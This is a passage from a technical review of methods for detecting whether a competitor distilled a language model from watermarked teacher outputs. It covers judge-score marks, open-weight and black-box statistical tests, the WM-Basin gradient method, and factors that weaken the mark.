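A student that receives only grades from the teacher, as Anthropic says DeepSeek's did, never sees any marked text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the mark in the grades. For each problem, the student writes 16 answers and a judge model scores them from 0 to 100. The owner has secretly chosen one side of several two-sided features, such as double or single quotation marks in code. Each problem concerns one feature. If an answer deserves at least 60 points and clearly shows one side of that feature, the judge returns

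r = r₀ + 5cφ,

cut off at 0 and 100. Here r₀ is the honest score, φ is +1 or −1 depending on which side the answer shows, and c is +1 or −1 depending on which side the owner chose. Other answers keep their honest scores.

Five points can have a large effect because the student trains with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 answers have an honest score of 80 and half show each side. Their scores become 85 and 75, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1, so the mark supplies the entire training signal. If the honest scores had a standard deviation of 20, the mark would contribute only about ±0.24. Two answers whose honest scores differ by more than 10 points always keep their order.

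Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B learned surface features, including whether a solution's last paragraph used "Therefore" or "So". The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B learned solution strategies, such as doing geometry with or without coordinates. With one feature, marked students chose the owner's side 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on honest scores. With four features at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and judge, and the marked students' accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher. For the largest student, doubling the adjustment to 10 points added less than 2 points to the effect and turned the small gain in accuracy into a small loss.

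To test a suspect, the owner sets it new problems and scores each correct answer +1 or −1, depending on which side it shows. Incorrect or unclear answers score zero. The team compared the suspect's average score with those of 100 innocent models from the same family. All eight marked students scored higher than every innocent model, which gives each a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 controls from other families crossed the threshold.

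A p-value from 100 reference models can't be lower than 1/101, and training each set of references took 16 to 20 million student answers. The p-value is also valid only if an innocent suspect resembles the references. Real models have habits of style, and four features allow only 16 secret codes. An innocent model with firm habits on all four would match a randomly chosen code one time in 16, however many questions the owner asked. The 40 controls are some reassurance, but they came from only two model families and were trained with the same recipe as the references.

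Li and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller can remove most of the mark. When they trained the largest student to prefer the opposite features, the effect fell from 15.4 to 1.8 points. The method would also be harder to use for a provider that sells a general chat model, which would have to recognise grading requests and alter the scores, including those given to honest customers.

### How the designs compare

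| | What the owner must control | What the student must copy | Tested against an ordinary green list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The teacher's choice of tokens, with a proxy running alongside | Word preferences after particular windows | Yes, in distillation and at similar teacher accuracy |
| Hwang and colleagues | The training of the owner's own model | Preferences between almost equally probable words | Yes, but the student was the owner's own model |
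| Ma and colleagues | The reasoning traces, before customers receive them | One planted statement | Yes, but with very few queries |
| Li and colleagues | The scores the teacher gives as a judge | No text, only a preference for features that earn higher scores | No, because there is no teacher text to mark |

Gu and colleagues found that students learn the distortion-free Gumbel-max watermark far better than the ordinary green list with the same two-token window, so the green list is a weak baseline for testing whether a new design is easier to learn. None of the four teams compared its design with a distortion-free watermark. A provider that already uses one, as Google and Anthropic do, therefore has no direct evidence that a proxy or a near-tie rule would work better.

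Marked scores could be used alongside such a watermark, since they cover students that never train on the teacher's text. A planted statement could also be used alongside it, but the model that rewrites the teacher's text to add the statement would have to apply the watermark itself, because the rewriting model's tokens replace the teacher's.

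## Testing a suspect model whose weights can be inspected

An owner who has the suspect's weights can test the suspect without having it generate any text. The owner runs it over the teacher's watermarked text and records which token it would have chosen next at every position. Sander and colleagues introduced this test in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) and call it "reading mode".

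### The procedure

With a green-list watermark, the owner

1. collects marked text from the teacher, ideally the text that the suspect may have trained on, and otherwise new text of the same kind;
2. runs the suspect over this text and records, at every position, the token to which it gives the highest probability;
3. uses the key and the teacher's preceding tokens to rebuild the green list for that position, and scores the recorded token 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it is not;
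4. skips any position whose window has already appeared in the same passage, and counts each pairing of a window with a predicted token only once in the whole test; and
5. adds up the scores and calculates how often chance alone would produce a total at least that high.

If the list covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the owner scores N positions, the total S for an unconnected model follows a binomial distribution, so the p-value is

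p = P(X ≥ S), where X ~ Binomial(N, γ).

For Gumbel-max, the owner applies the usual gamma-distribution test to the predicted tokens.

An innocent suspect does not test positive just because it is capable, even though the teacher's text is full of green tokens and a capable model often predicts the next token correctly. The suspect predicts from the earlier text, which contains no information about the green list for a new window. Its top prediction matches the teacher's token more often when that prediction happens to be green and less often when it isn't, but over the whole text its top predictions are green about as often as chance would make them.

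This argument fails if someone selects the text for its greenness after the teacher has written it. With the WaterMax watermark, the teacher writes several ordinary versions of a passage, and the program keeps the one with the most green tokens. That favours passages whose most natural next words happen to be green, and an innocent model with similar habits prefers those words too. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open-weight test, run on an innocent model with about 100,000 tokens of such text, gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary green list. By the same reasoning, an owner who fed the suspect only the recorded answers with the strongest mark would risk accusing an innocent developer.

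### Why repeated and copied text causes false alarms

Counting repeats as separate evidence makes the p-value too small. Suppose an innocent model's count is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which happens by chance about one time in fifteen. If every position appears ten times and the owner counts them all, the excess grows tenfold but the calculated standard deviation grows only by √10. The count then appears to be 4.7 standard deviations above average, which gives a p-value of about one in a million.

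Copying from earlier in the passage can also inflate the suspect's count of green tokens. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains "The weather is nice" twice. When the suspect reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just read that sentence. If the teacher chose "nice" the first time because it was green, the suspect's prediction is also green, even though the suspect only copied it. Skipping windows that have already appeared in the passage removes these cases.

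The team tested both rules on a student trained only on unmarked text, which should get an average p-value of 0.5. The average was 0.053 when they removed duplicate pairings but allowed copying, and 0.46 with both rules. Without the second rule, the error is larger in the black-box version of the test, because the suspect can copy from marked questions into its answers. The same student's average p-value in that version was below 10⁻³⁰.

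In a larger check with eight watermarks and 24 sets of text, each of more than 1.5 million tokens, the average was again close to 0.5, though slightly below. The team suspects that overlapping phrases leave some dependence between scores. All these checks used a single innocent student, so they show that the calculation works but not how a wide range of innocent models would score.

Fernandez and colleagues also warn that a key may happen to favour common phrases, which would raise the chance rate from, say, 50 per cent to 50.5. That shift is a harmless one standard deviation over 10,000 positions, but it would be 4.7 standard deviations if it persisted over 225,000. Counting each pairing once makes this unlikely, because a common phrase can no longer dominate the count. The owner can also check the key in advance. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and kept the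 one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. Their texts were only 800 characters long, so an owner who plans a much larger test should run a larger check.

With the older synonym watermarks, a small error in the assumed chance rate has a larger effect as the amount of text grows. When Sander and colleagues ran the test for these watermarks on unmarked questions and answers, ten lines gave a harmless p-value of 0.76, but a thousand lines gave about 10⁻¹², which would falsely indicate a watermark.

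### How many positions the test needs

The earlier sample-size formula, z²γ(1 − γ)/ε², also applies to a model's predictions, where γ is the chance rate and ε is the student's excess over it. If 25 per cent of tokens would be favoured by chance and 27 per cent of the student's predictions are favoured, then ε = 0.02 and the owner needs about 8,500 distinct positions to reach a p-value of one in 100,000 (z ≈ 4.26). At 26 per cent, the owner needs about 34,000, because halving the excess quadruples the number.

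With exactly that many positions, such a student reaches the threshold only about half the time, because its count varies around the average. To detect it 95 per cent of the time, the owner needs roughly twice as many positions, or about 16,600 at 27 per cent and 66,000 at 26 per cent.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* provides a check on this arithmetic. It describes models with a billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that included watermarked test questions. In one set of models, 53 per cent of the predictions were green, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The formula predicts a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for 5,000 positions and 10⁻³⁸ for 47,000. The measured values were 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³⁹, and rounding in the 53 per cent is enough to explain the difference.

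The 5,000 positions came from a watermark with no window and the 47,000 from one with a two-token window, on the same questions. Each pairing counts only once, and a longer window produces more distinct pairings from the same text. The longer window therefore gave much stronger evidence here, although it usually weakens what a student learns. These students had trained on the questions 16 times, which was apparently enough to learn the two-token preferences as well as the simpler ones. If an owner has only a little known text, a very short window can leave too few positions to score.

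Sander and colleagues found that adding more text eventually stops lowering the p-values. A likely reason is that the added text contains more and more windows that the student rarely or never saw in training, so the average excess falls as the number of positions rises.

### The founding experiment

In their 2024 experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B as the teacher. It generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all, using a green-list watermark with δ = 3, a two-token window and a quarter of the vocabulary on the list. They made six training sets of the same size, in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the pairs were watermarked, and the same teacher generated the remaining pairs without a watermark. The student was the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, which had been trained on different data from the teacher. They trained it for three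 passes through each set.

When the owner knew the training texts, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ even when only 1 per cent of the pairs, about 140,000 tokens, were marked. When the owner did not know them, the team fed the student new marked pairs from the same teacher and scored 225,000 positions. This gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5 per cent of the training text was marked and below 10⁻¹⁰ when 10 per cent was.

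The trace behind the 5 per cent result is very small. Over 225,000 positions, a p-value of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 25.4 per cent green predictions, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. When all the training text was marked, 10,000 positions gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², or roughly 30 per cent green predictions.

Known texts give stronger evidence because the student has seen all their windows. It also sees the whole passage that preceded each token in training, which helps it recall the teacher's choice. The team also tested mixtures of training texts and new ones, with 5 per cent of the student's training data marked. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when 0.1 or 1 per cent of the test text came from the training set. It fell to 10⁻¹⁶ at 5 per cent and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10 per cent.

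The evidence was about as strong with Llama-2 teachers of 13 and 65 billion parameters as with the 7-billion one. The source of the unmarked text mattered more than the teacher's size. With 10 per cent of the pairs marked, the average p-value was 10⁻¹⁵ when the same teacher had written the other 90 per cent, and 10⁻³² when people had written it. The team guesses that human text shares fewer phrases with the marked text, and so contains fewer examples that shift the student's preferences back towards their natural proportions.

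Sander and colleagues caution that 5 per cent is not a universal threshold, because the result depends on the watermark and the training method. They also trained only one student for each setting and averaged the results over different test texts, so the reported spread covers the choice of test text but not variation between training runs.

### Comparison with membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. It needs no watermark, so it is the natural alternative for an owner who has the suspect model's weights.

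Sander and colleagues built a test of this kind. They cut the recorded answers into 256-token pieces and calculated the student's average penalty on each piece, adjusted for the text's complexity, which they estimated by compressing the text. They then compared the results with those for new text from the same teacher. They calculated the p-value with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

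If the owner knew exactly which texts the student had trained on, membership inference could reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, so a watermark adds little in that case. But once the training texts made up less than about 2 per cent of the owner's record, membership inference could not detect a difference, and with no training texts in the record its result was random. The watermark test still gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 0.1 per cent of the record had been used for training. The watermark is therefore most valuable to an owner who doesn't know which texts the competitor used.

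Membership inference also depends on how often the student saw the text. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) inserted the questions from four benchmarks once each into 6.7 billion tokens of training text. Five membership-inference methods were no better than chance at distinguishing these questions from unseen ones.

The watermark test can fail under similar conditions. Rastogi and colleagues marked two benchmarks with a green list at δ = 2 and inserted each question four times into 2 billion tokens. The open-weight test missed both, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, a stronger mark with δ = 4 did better after four repetitions, but the p-values ranged from about 0.06 to 10⁻⁶ across three benchmarks. These conditions are harder than those in most distillation, where the teacher's text makes up much of a late training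 stage.

Rastogi and colleagues' own method detected both benchmarks that the open-weight test had missed. They write several versions of each document under different keys, publish one and keep the others private. They then compare how well a model predicts the published version of each document with how well it predicts the private ones on average. The versions differ only in their keys and by chance, so a model that wasn't trained on the published versions should not consistently predict them better.

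A provider could adapt this to distillation by having the same version of the teacher answer old questions again under keys it never used in service. But it would need a fairly clean record of what the competitor had used. In Rastogi and colleagues' tests, the method worked reliably when at least 40 per cent of a benchmark's questions were in the training text, a much higher share than the watermark test needed in 2024.

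### Distillation of reasoning traces

The 2024 student learned from short answers, but in the TextSeal experiments of May 2026, Sander and colleagues trained students on reasoning traces. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 5,000 mathematics problems under each of three watermarks and once without any. The team discarded traces that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, and trained a Qwen2.5-3B student on each remaining set by adjusting a small number of added weights. They then ran the open-weight test on the same traces, as an owner who knows the training texts could. After they removed repeats, 1.4 to 2.2 million positions remained for each watermark.

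| Watermark | Traces kept | p-value for the student | Student's accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | not reported | 75.5 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9 |

All three watermarks transferred to the student. Before this training, the student solved 64.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems. The differences in accuracy between the watermarks probably mean little. When the team repeated the experiment with 1,991 traces for each method, the unmarked and SynthID-Text students both scored 78.8 per cent, and the Gumbel-max student scored lowest, at 77.7 per cent.

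These p-values are tiny mainly because the test covers so many positions. For Gumbel-max, the result corresponds to an average score of less than 1.01 per predicted token, compared with 1 expected by chance. The teacher's own text would score far higher.

TextSeal's lead over Gumbel-max does not show that students learn its watermark better, because its student had more and longer traces to learn from. Gumbel-max often sent the teacher into loops, and the filter removed those traces. With equal amounts of training text, Gumbel-max left the stronger signal. The team also gave extra weight to high-entropy tokens when scoring TextSeal but not the other two. In a separate comparison of weighting formulas, the weighting alone lowered TextSeal's p-value from 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

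Those last figures appear to describe the same student, traces and weighting as the table, yet the p-value is more than 70 orders of magnitude smaller, and the paper doesn't explain why. Either value would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark trace, but the discrepancy makes the exact size of TextSeal's advantage unreliable. The missing p-value for the unmarked student is a more serious problem. Running the three keys on that student would have shown directly whether the test avoids false positives.

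### What the owner needs for the strongest test

To get evidence as strong as in the TextSeal experiment, an owner needs the suspect's weights, the key and the answers the suspect trained on. The owner always has the key, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. Testing a small model also takes little compute. A million tokens took about two hours on one graphics processor with the 7-billion-parameter student of 2024.

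The answers are the hardest part to obtain. Sander and colleagues say the most realistic case is one in which the owner doesn't know the training texts, because a distiller can use accounts that the provider cannot identify. If the provider ran the test on all its traffic, almost all the text it fed the suspect would be unrelated, and the test would be no stronger than one with newly written text.

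Tracing the accounts would change this. If a provider had watermarked and kept the exchanges it traced to a developer, and the developer had trained on even a tenth of them, the record would be as useful as the one that gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in 2024. Account tracing and watermarking therefore work best together, because tracing finds the text and the watermark shows whether a model was trained on it. The benefit would be smaller where resellers mix traffic from different customers.

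Differences in vocabulary are a further obstacle. The teachers and students in the 2024 and TextSeal experiments came from related model families that divide text into tokens in nearly the same way. A competitor's model often divides it differently, so some of its predictions will not match any single token in the teacher's vocabulary. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* recommends scoring only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. This leaves fewer positions to score, especially with a long window, so the owner needs more text.

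## Testing a suspect model that can only be queried

When a competitor keeps its model's weights private, the owner can test only the text that the model writes.

### Counting favoured tokens in the suspect's answers

In 2024, Sander and colleagues designed a black-box version of their test for this situation. The owner

1. sends the suspect thousands of questions, ideally the ones that the suspected distiller once asked the teacher;
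2. lists every window in the teacher's marked answers to those questions or, if the questions are unknown, in newly generated marked text of the same kind;
3. scores a token in the suspect's answers only if its window is on the list;
4. skips windows that also appear in the question, and counts each pairing of a window with a token only once; and
5. calculates the p-value from the total, as in the open-weight test.

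The list of windows helps because a student learns the token preferences set by the key separately for each window, so tokens that follow windows absent from its training text only add noise. In one experiment, 1 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked, and the owner knew which part. Using the list in a test on 75,000 tokens lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

The list helped much less when the owner didn't know the training text. With 10 per cent of that text watermarked, the list lowered the average p-value only from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The owner could list only windows that were likely to have been in the training text, and many of them were not.

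Sander and colleagues ran the main black-box test on the same Llama students as the open-weight test. They sent about 10,000 questions and collected 1.5 million tokens, of which about 600,000 were left to score. When the owner knew the training text, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ with only 1 per cent of that text marked. When the owner didn't know the text, about 10 per cent had to be marked for a p-value below 10⁻⁵, twice the share needed for the open-weight test. For a student with 10 per cent of its training text marked, the average p-value after 250,000 tokens was 10⁻³ in the black-box test and 10⁻¹² in the open-weight test.

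### When the owner knows the questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No TRACE*, focused on the case where the owner can ask the suspect the questions it was trained on. They had a model rewrite four question-and-answer collections with SynthID-Text and trained three small students on each. They then asked the students the original questions and collected 100,000 tokens. They scored only the 40,000 tokens with the highest entropy, as estimated by another model, because a student learns most about the watermark key at high-entropy tokens.

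Ten of the twelve p-values were below 10⁻⁸, and the smallest was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷². The other two, both for the student Phi-3-mini, were 0.03 and 0.05. DE-COP, which needs no watermark and tests whether the suspect model can identify its training text in a multiple-choice quiz, gave p-values below 0.01 in only three of the twelve cases.

The smallest of these values are probably too small, because Zhang and colleagues' formula counts repeated phrases as separate evidence. The results still suggest that a provider could get strong evidence from fairly little text if it has traced a distiller's accounts and so knows the questions.

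### Why more text can make the older test worse

When the owner doesn't know the questions, the 2024 test depends on exact token windows that appear often enough in the training text for the student to learn a preference, and appear again in the student's answers. Few three-token windows meet both conditions.

Collecting more answers does not solve this. Chang and colleagues ran the test on increasing amounts of text from 100 student models and found that the detection rate peaked within the first half million tokens and then fell. They attribute the fall to counting each pairing only once, which limits the available evidence while the number of scored tokens keeps growing.

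Suppose a student writes "a wide" a thousand times and continues with "range", the favoured word, 880 times and with "variety" 120 times. The test records only one favoured pairing and one unfavoured pairing, the same as for a model that uses the two words equally often. In a small sample where "a wide" appears once, the student probably continues with "range", so the test gets some evidence from this window.

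The owner can't simply drop the rule against counting repeated text, since the repeats would make the p-value far too small. A test that counts repeats needs another way to calculate how often chance would produce the same result.

### Comparing the suspect with a thousand keys

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues introduced WM-Basin, a test for suspect models that can only be queried. It compares the suspect's text with text that the teacher generates under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys, which the owner draws the same way but never deploys. A student trained on text watermarked with the real key should produce text slightly closer to the teacher's text under that key than to its text under the decoys.

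WM-Basin measures this similarity with gradients. For a given text, a gradient lists how fast the logarithm of the text's probability rises as each adjustable weight in the model increases. Adjusting the weights slightly along the gradient would therefore make the model more likely to write that text. For example, following the gradient from answers that often contain "a wide range" would make the model more likely to write "range" after "a wide", whereas answers that more often use "a wide variety" would make "variety" more likely. An average gradient over many answers combines thousands of such wording habits, and the more frequent ones influence it more.

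The owner computes every gradient on a small model of their own, called the probe, and so never needs the suspect's weights. In the main experiments, the owner

1. trains the probe, Qwen2.5-3B, briefly on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher, then fixes its weights;
2. has the teacher answer 512 questions under the real key and under each of the 999 decoy keys;
3. computes the probe's gradient for each answer, compresses it to 8,192 numbers in a way that roughly preserves angles, and averages the gradients for each key;
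4. collects answers from 43 public models that never learned from the marked text, computes their gradients, and finds the 100 directions in which these gradients vary most;
5. puts 1,900 different questions to the suspect and averages the gradients of its answers;
6. removes the 100 directions from the suspect's gradient and from the 1,000 reference gradients; and
7. ranks the keys by how closely each one's remaining gradient points in the same direction as the suspect's.

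The measure in the last step is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Removing the shared directions matters because the answers all solve similar problems in similar formats, so their gradients look alike. Suppose a gradient had only three numbers and the first reflected the task. If the suspect's gradient is (10, 1, 0), the real key's is (10, 1, 0.5) and a decoy's is (10, 0, 1), the suspect's similarities to the real key and the decoy are 0.999 and 0.990, which are hard to tell apart. Without the first number, they are 0.89 and 0. In the experiments with a one-token window, removing the shared directions raised the detection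 rate from 70 to 92 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

Chang and colleagues designed the method around their finding that the watermark occupies its own direction in a student's weights. Whether or not that interpretation is right, the ranking requires only that the student's text be more similar to the teacher's text under the real key than under other keys.

### From a rank to a p-value

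The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000.

If the suspect has no link to the real key, that key is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 keys, because all of them are random and the procedure treats them alike. It would rank first one time in 1,000, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.001. Ranking tenth gives 0.01. Repeated phrases in the suspect's answers don't invalidate the calculation, because the owner compares the same answers with every key.

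The disadvantage is that a test with 1,000 keys cannot give a p-value below 0.001, however strong the watermark is. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 decoys plus the real key.

The guarantee also holds only on average over randomly drawn keys. An owner uses one key for a long time, and that key may happen to favour phrases that many innocent models often produce. Chang and colleagues checked this by treating each of the 1,000 keys in turn as the real one and testing the public models at three temperatures. At a threshold that should flag 5 per cent of innocent models, the median key flagged 4.3 per cent, but one key in ten flagged about 10 per cent or more, and the worst flagged about 25 per cent. The team estimates that if all 1,000 keys were perfectly fair, chance alone would give the worst a rate of about 13.5 per cent. An owner can run the same check and discard an unlucky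 key before using it.

Public models are a fairly easy control because they have not learned from the teacher. The team also trained 50 students on unmarked answers from the same teacher, and the test flagged none of them, even at the 5 per cent threshold. This result is better evidence that WM-Basin responds to the key and not just to the teacher's style.

### Detection across 24 student models

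The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the teacher and watermarked its mathematical reasoning traces with TextSeal. The team distilled them into 24 student models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. For each window length, they trained 50 students of each kind, or 1,200 in total. They ran the 2024 test on the same answers for comparison.

| Detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 5 / 1 / 0.1% | WM-Basin | 2024 test |
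|---|---|---|
| 1-token window | 92 / 86 / 79 | 71 / 52 / 29 |
| 2-token window | 86 / 78 / 66 | 52 / 29 / 12 |
| 3-token window | 80 / 65 / 45 | 20 / 7 / 1.3 |

The owner in this experiment had two advantages. The students learned only from marked traces, and the test queried the suspects with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each question) that the distiller had used in training. A real owner may not know that prompt.

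The comparison also used the 2024 test without weighting tokens by their entropy. Sander and colleagues later added this weighting for TextSeal, and it makes the test considerably stronger. For 50 students of one kind with a one-token window, it raised the test's detection rate from 28 to 60 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With a three-token window, it raised the rate from 8 to 24 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while WM-Basin detected 98 per cent of the same students. WM-Basin therefore still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the main table shows.

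The 2024 test excluded repeats throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of WM-Basin's advantage comes from gradients and how much from using repeated text. To help separate the two, an owner could count favoured tokens with repeats included and rank that simpler score against decoys.

### The students that WM-Basin missed

Chang and colleagues say that detection depends on how well a student learned the task, not on its architecture, and conclude that a distiller can avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. The results broadly support them. With a three-token window and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, WM-Basin detected 92 per cent of the Qwen3-8B-Instruct students, which solved about 90 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, but at most 4 per cent of the two smallest models' students, which solved hardly any.

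Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 per cent of the problems, but WM-Basin detected only 24 per cent of its students under the same conditions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 39 per cent, and WM-Basin detected 44 per cent of its students. A competitor could therefore end up with a capable model that usually escapes detection, perhaps without trying to.

The two Gemma models are exceptions for a different reason. They learned little mathematics but did pick up the watermark, and WM-Basin mostly missed it in their text. With a one-token window and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, WM-Basin detected 7 per cent of the Gemma-2-2B students, while the 2024 test detected 88 per cent.

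Vocabulary may be part of the reason. When the team tested Qwen students with probes from other families, detection fell most with the probes whose vocabularies were least like the students'. With a three-token window and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detection rate was 89 per cent with the usual Qwen probe, 57 per cent with a Gemma probe and 34 per cent with a SmolLM2 probe. A Qwen probe may suit Gemma students poorly for the same reason, but the team didn't try a Gemma probe on them. However, Llama students, whose vocabulary also differs from Qwen's, were much easier to detect.

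Both tests can use the same answers, so an owner loses little by running both. Halving the p-value threshold for each test keeps the overall false positive rate at the intended level.

### Different teachers and watermarks

The team also distilled Qwen2.5-3B from three other teachers, using TextSeal with a three-token window. Each figure in the table is based on up to 100 students.

| Detection rate (%) at false positive rates of 1 / 0.1% | WM-Basin | 2024 test |
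|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99 / 88 | 9 / 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 76 / 30 | 10 / 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 97 / 91 | 74 / 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 87 / 64 |

The team calls WM-Basin robust across teachers, and this is true at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, where it detected at least 96 per cent of every teacher's students. At 0.1 per cent, a rate closer to what an accusation would need, it detected 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the teacher. The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because its students went through their training traces three times, while the other three teachers' students did so eight times.

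Repetition explains much of the variation in the 2024 test's results. Repeats made up 65 per cent of two-word contexts in the answers of gpt-oss students, compared with 92 per cent for the most repetitive Llama students. Varied writing gives the test fewer windows that match the teacher's.

WM-Basin can test any watermark that uses a key, because the owner needs only samples of the teacher's text under different keys. In another experiment, the team trained 50 student models on each of four watermarks that use a three-token window.

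| Detection rate (%) | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | 2024 test with entropy weighting, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| TextSeal | 84 | 98 | 24 |
| SynthID-Text | 78 | 96 | 22 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 34 | 68 | 10 |

The green list was the hardest to detect, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that students learn Gumbel-max more easily. The SynthID-Text result is the most relevant to current services, because Google and Anthropic each use that watermark or a version of it. With a one-token window, WM-Basin detected all 50 SynthID-Text students even at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Anthropic has not published its window length, so we can't predict from these results how easily it could detect a student of Claude.

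### Matching the subject of the test

WM-Basin works well only if the owner's questions cover roughly the subject that the student learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues took 100 students that had learned from OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five subjects. For each subject, they rebuilt the whole procedure with questions on that subject and without the distiller's system prompt. At the table's false positive rate of 1 per cent, a detection rate of about 1 per cent is no better than chance.

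| Detection rate (%) | WM-Basin, 1-token window | 2024 test, 1-token window | WM-Basin, 3-token window | 2024 test, 3-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from OpenR1-Math | 100 | 49 | 83 | 12 |
| MATH | 74 | 49 | 38 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 14 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Code | 5 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Chat | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

GSM8K problems are much simpler than those in OpenR1-Math, and even this difference removed most of the signal. An owner who suspects only that a competitor copied "mathematics" could query the model with the wrong kind and find nothing. The 2024 test did better than WM-Basin on code with a one-token window, probably because very common short windows appear in text about any subject.

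The first row also shows the effect of not knowing the system prompt. The team says that a new prompt does not by itself prevent detection. But it considerably weakens the strictest test, which uses a three-token window and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. In that test, WM-Basin detected 45 per cent of these students, compared with 88 per cent of similar students when it used the distiller's prompt.

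Account records can help a provider choose which subject to test the suspect model on. If suspicious accounts mostly asked for solutions to competition mathematics, the provider can test the model on similar problems. Without such records, it can try several subjects, but each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. For five tests at a threshold of 0.001, the combined false positive rate is up to 0.5 per cent.

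Sander and colleagues suggest combining the p-values from several kinds of text with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. For example, two independent p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.001. This helps if the watermark shows weakly in several kinds of text, but many negative results weaken the evidence from a single strong one.

Chang and colleagues trained all their student models on mathematical reasoning, so the low scores on code show only that a mark learned from mathematics is hard to find in code. WM-Basin might still work on a student that learned to program from marked answers, but nobody has yet reported that experiment.

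### Queries and computing time

Most of the computation happens before the owner tests a suspect model. Each reference gradient takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so the set of 1,000 takes about 450 hours. The teacher also has to write 512 answers under each key, or 512,000 in all. This is feasible for a 14-billion-parameter teacher but would take much more computation for a leading commercial model. The finished set takes about 31 megabytes, and the owner can reuse it for every suspect. In the subject experiment, however, the team built a new set for each subject. Lowering the smallest possible p-value to 0.0001 would require ten times as many keys and about 4,500 hours.

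Testing one suspect takes 1,900 questions and about 1.6 hours of computing, and the owner must also pay for the answers. The students wrote about 10 million tokens, but the test scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer, or about a million in total. An owner who can limit the answers' length would therefore pay for far fewer tokens. Unlike the 2024 test, WM-Basin never became less accurate with more text. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected every student with a one-token or two-token window after 0.6 million tokens.

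The 1,900 questions are few enough to pass as ordinary use, but the answers have to contain the kind of text the student model learned from the teacher. The student models in these experiments output their reasoning, so the first 512 tokens were mainly that kind of text. If a competitor's service hides the reasoning and returns only a short solution, the owner has much less text to test.

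## What weakens or removes the mark in the student

Many ordinary training decisions weaken the mark in a student, whether or not its developer knows the teacher's text was watermarked. For example, the developer may mix the teacher's text with other data or train the student further for unrelated reasons.

### The marked share of the training data

In the earlier example, a marked teacher continued "a wide" with "range" 88 per cent of the time instead of 50. If a tenth of the student's training text comes from that teacher, and the rest uses "range" and "variety" equally often, "range" follows "a wide" about 54 per cent of the time. The student can then learn only a tenth of the original excess, and detecting it by counting favoured tokens takes about a hundred times as much text.

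Chang and colleagues varied how many of 1,900 reasoning traces carried the mark, with the rest being unmarked traces from the same teacher. They used a three-token window and trained 50 students for each share. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10 per cent or fewer of the traces were marked, but it detected over 90 per cent of students once the share reached 75 per cent. The 2024 black-box test never detected more than 2 per cent of students, even when every trace was marked.

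These results are compatible with the 2024 experiment, in which Sander and colleagues got a p-value below 10⁻⁵ with only 5 per cent of the training text marked, because that experiment used an open-weight test. Such a test uses the student's predictions on text full of the teacher's windows, so it can detect a much smaller excess than WM-Basin, which uses only the text the student happens to write.

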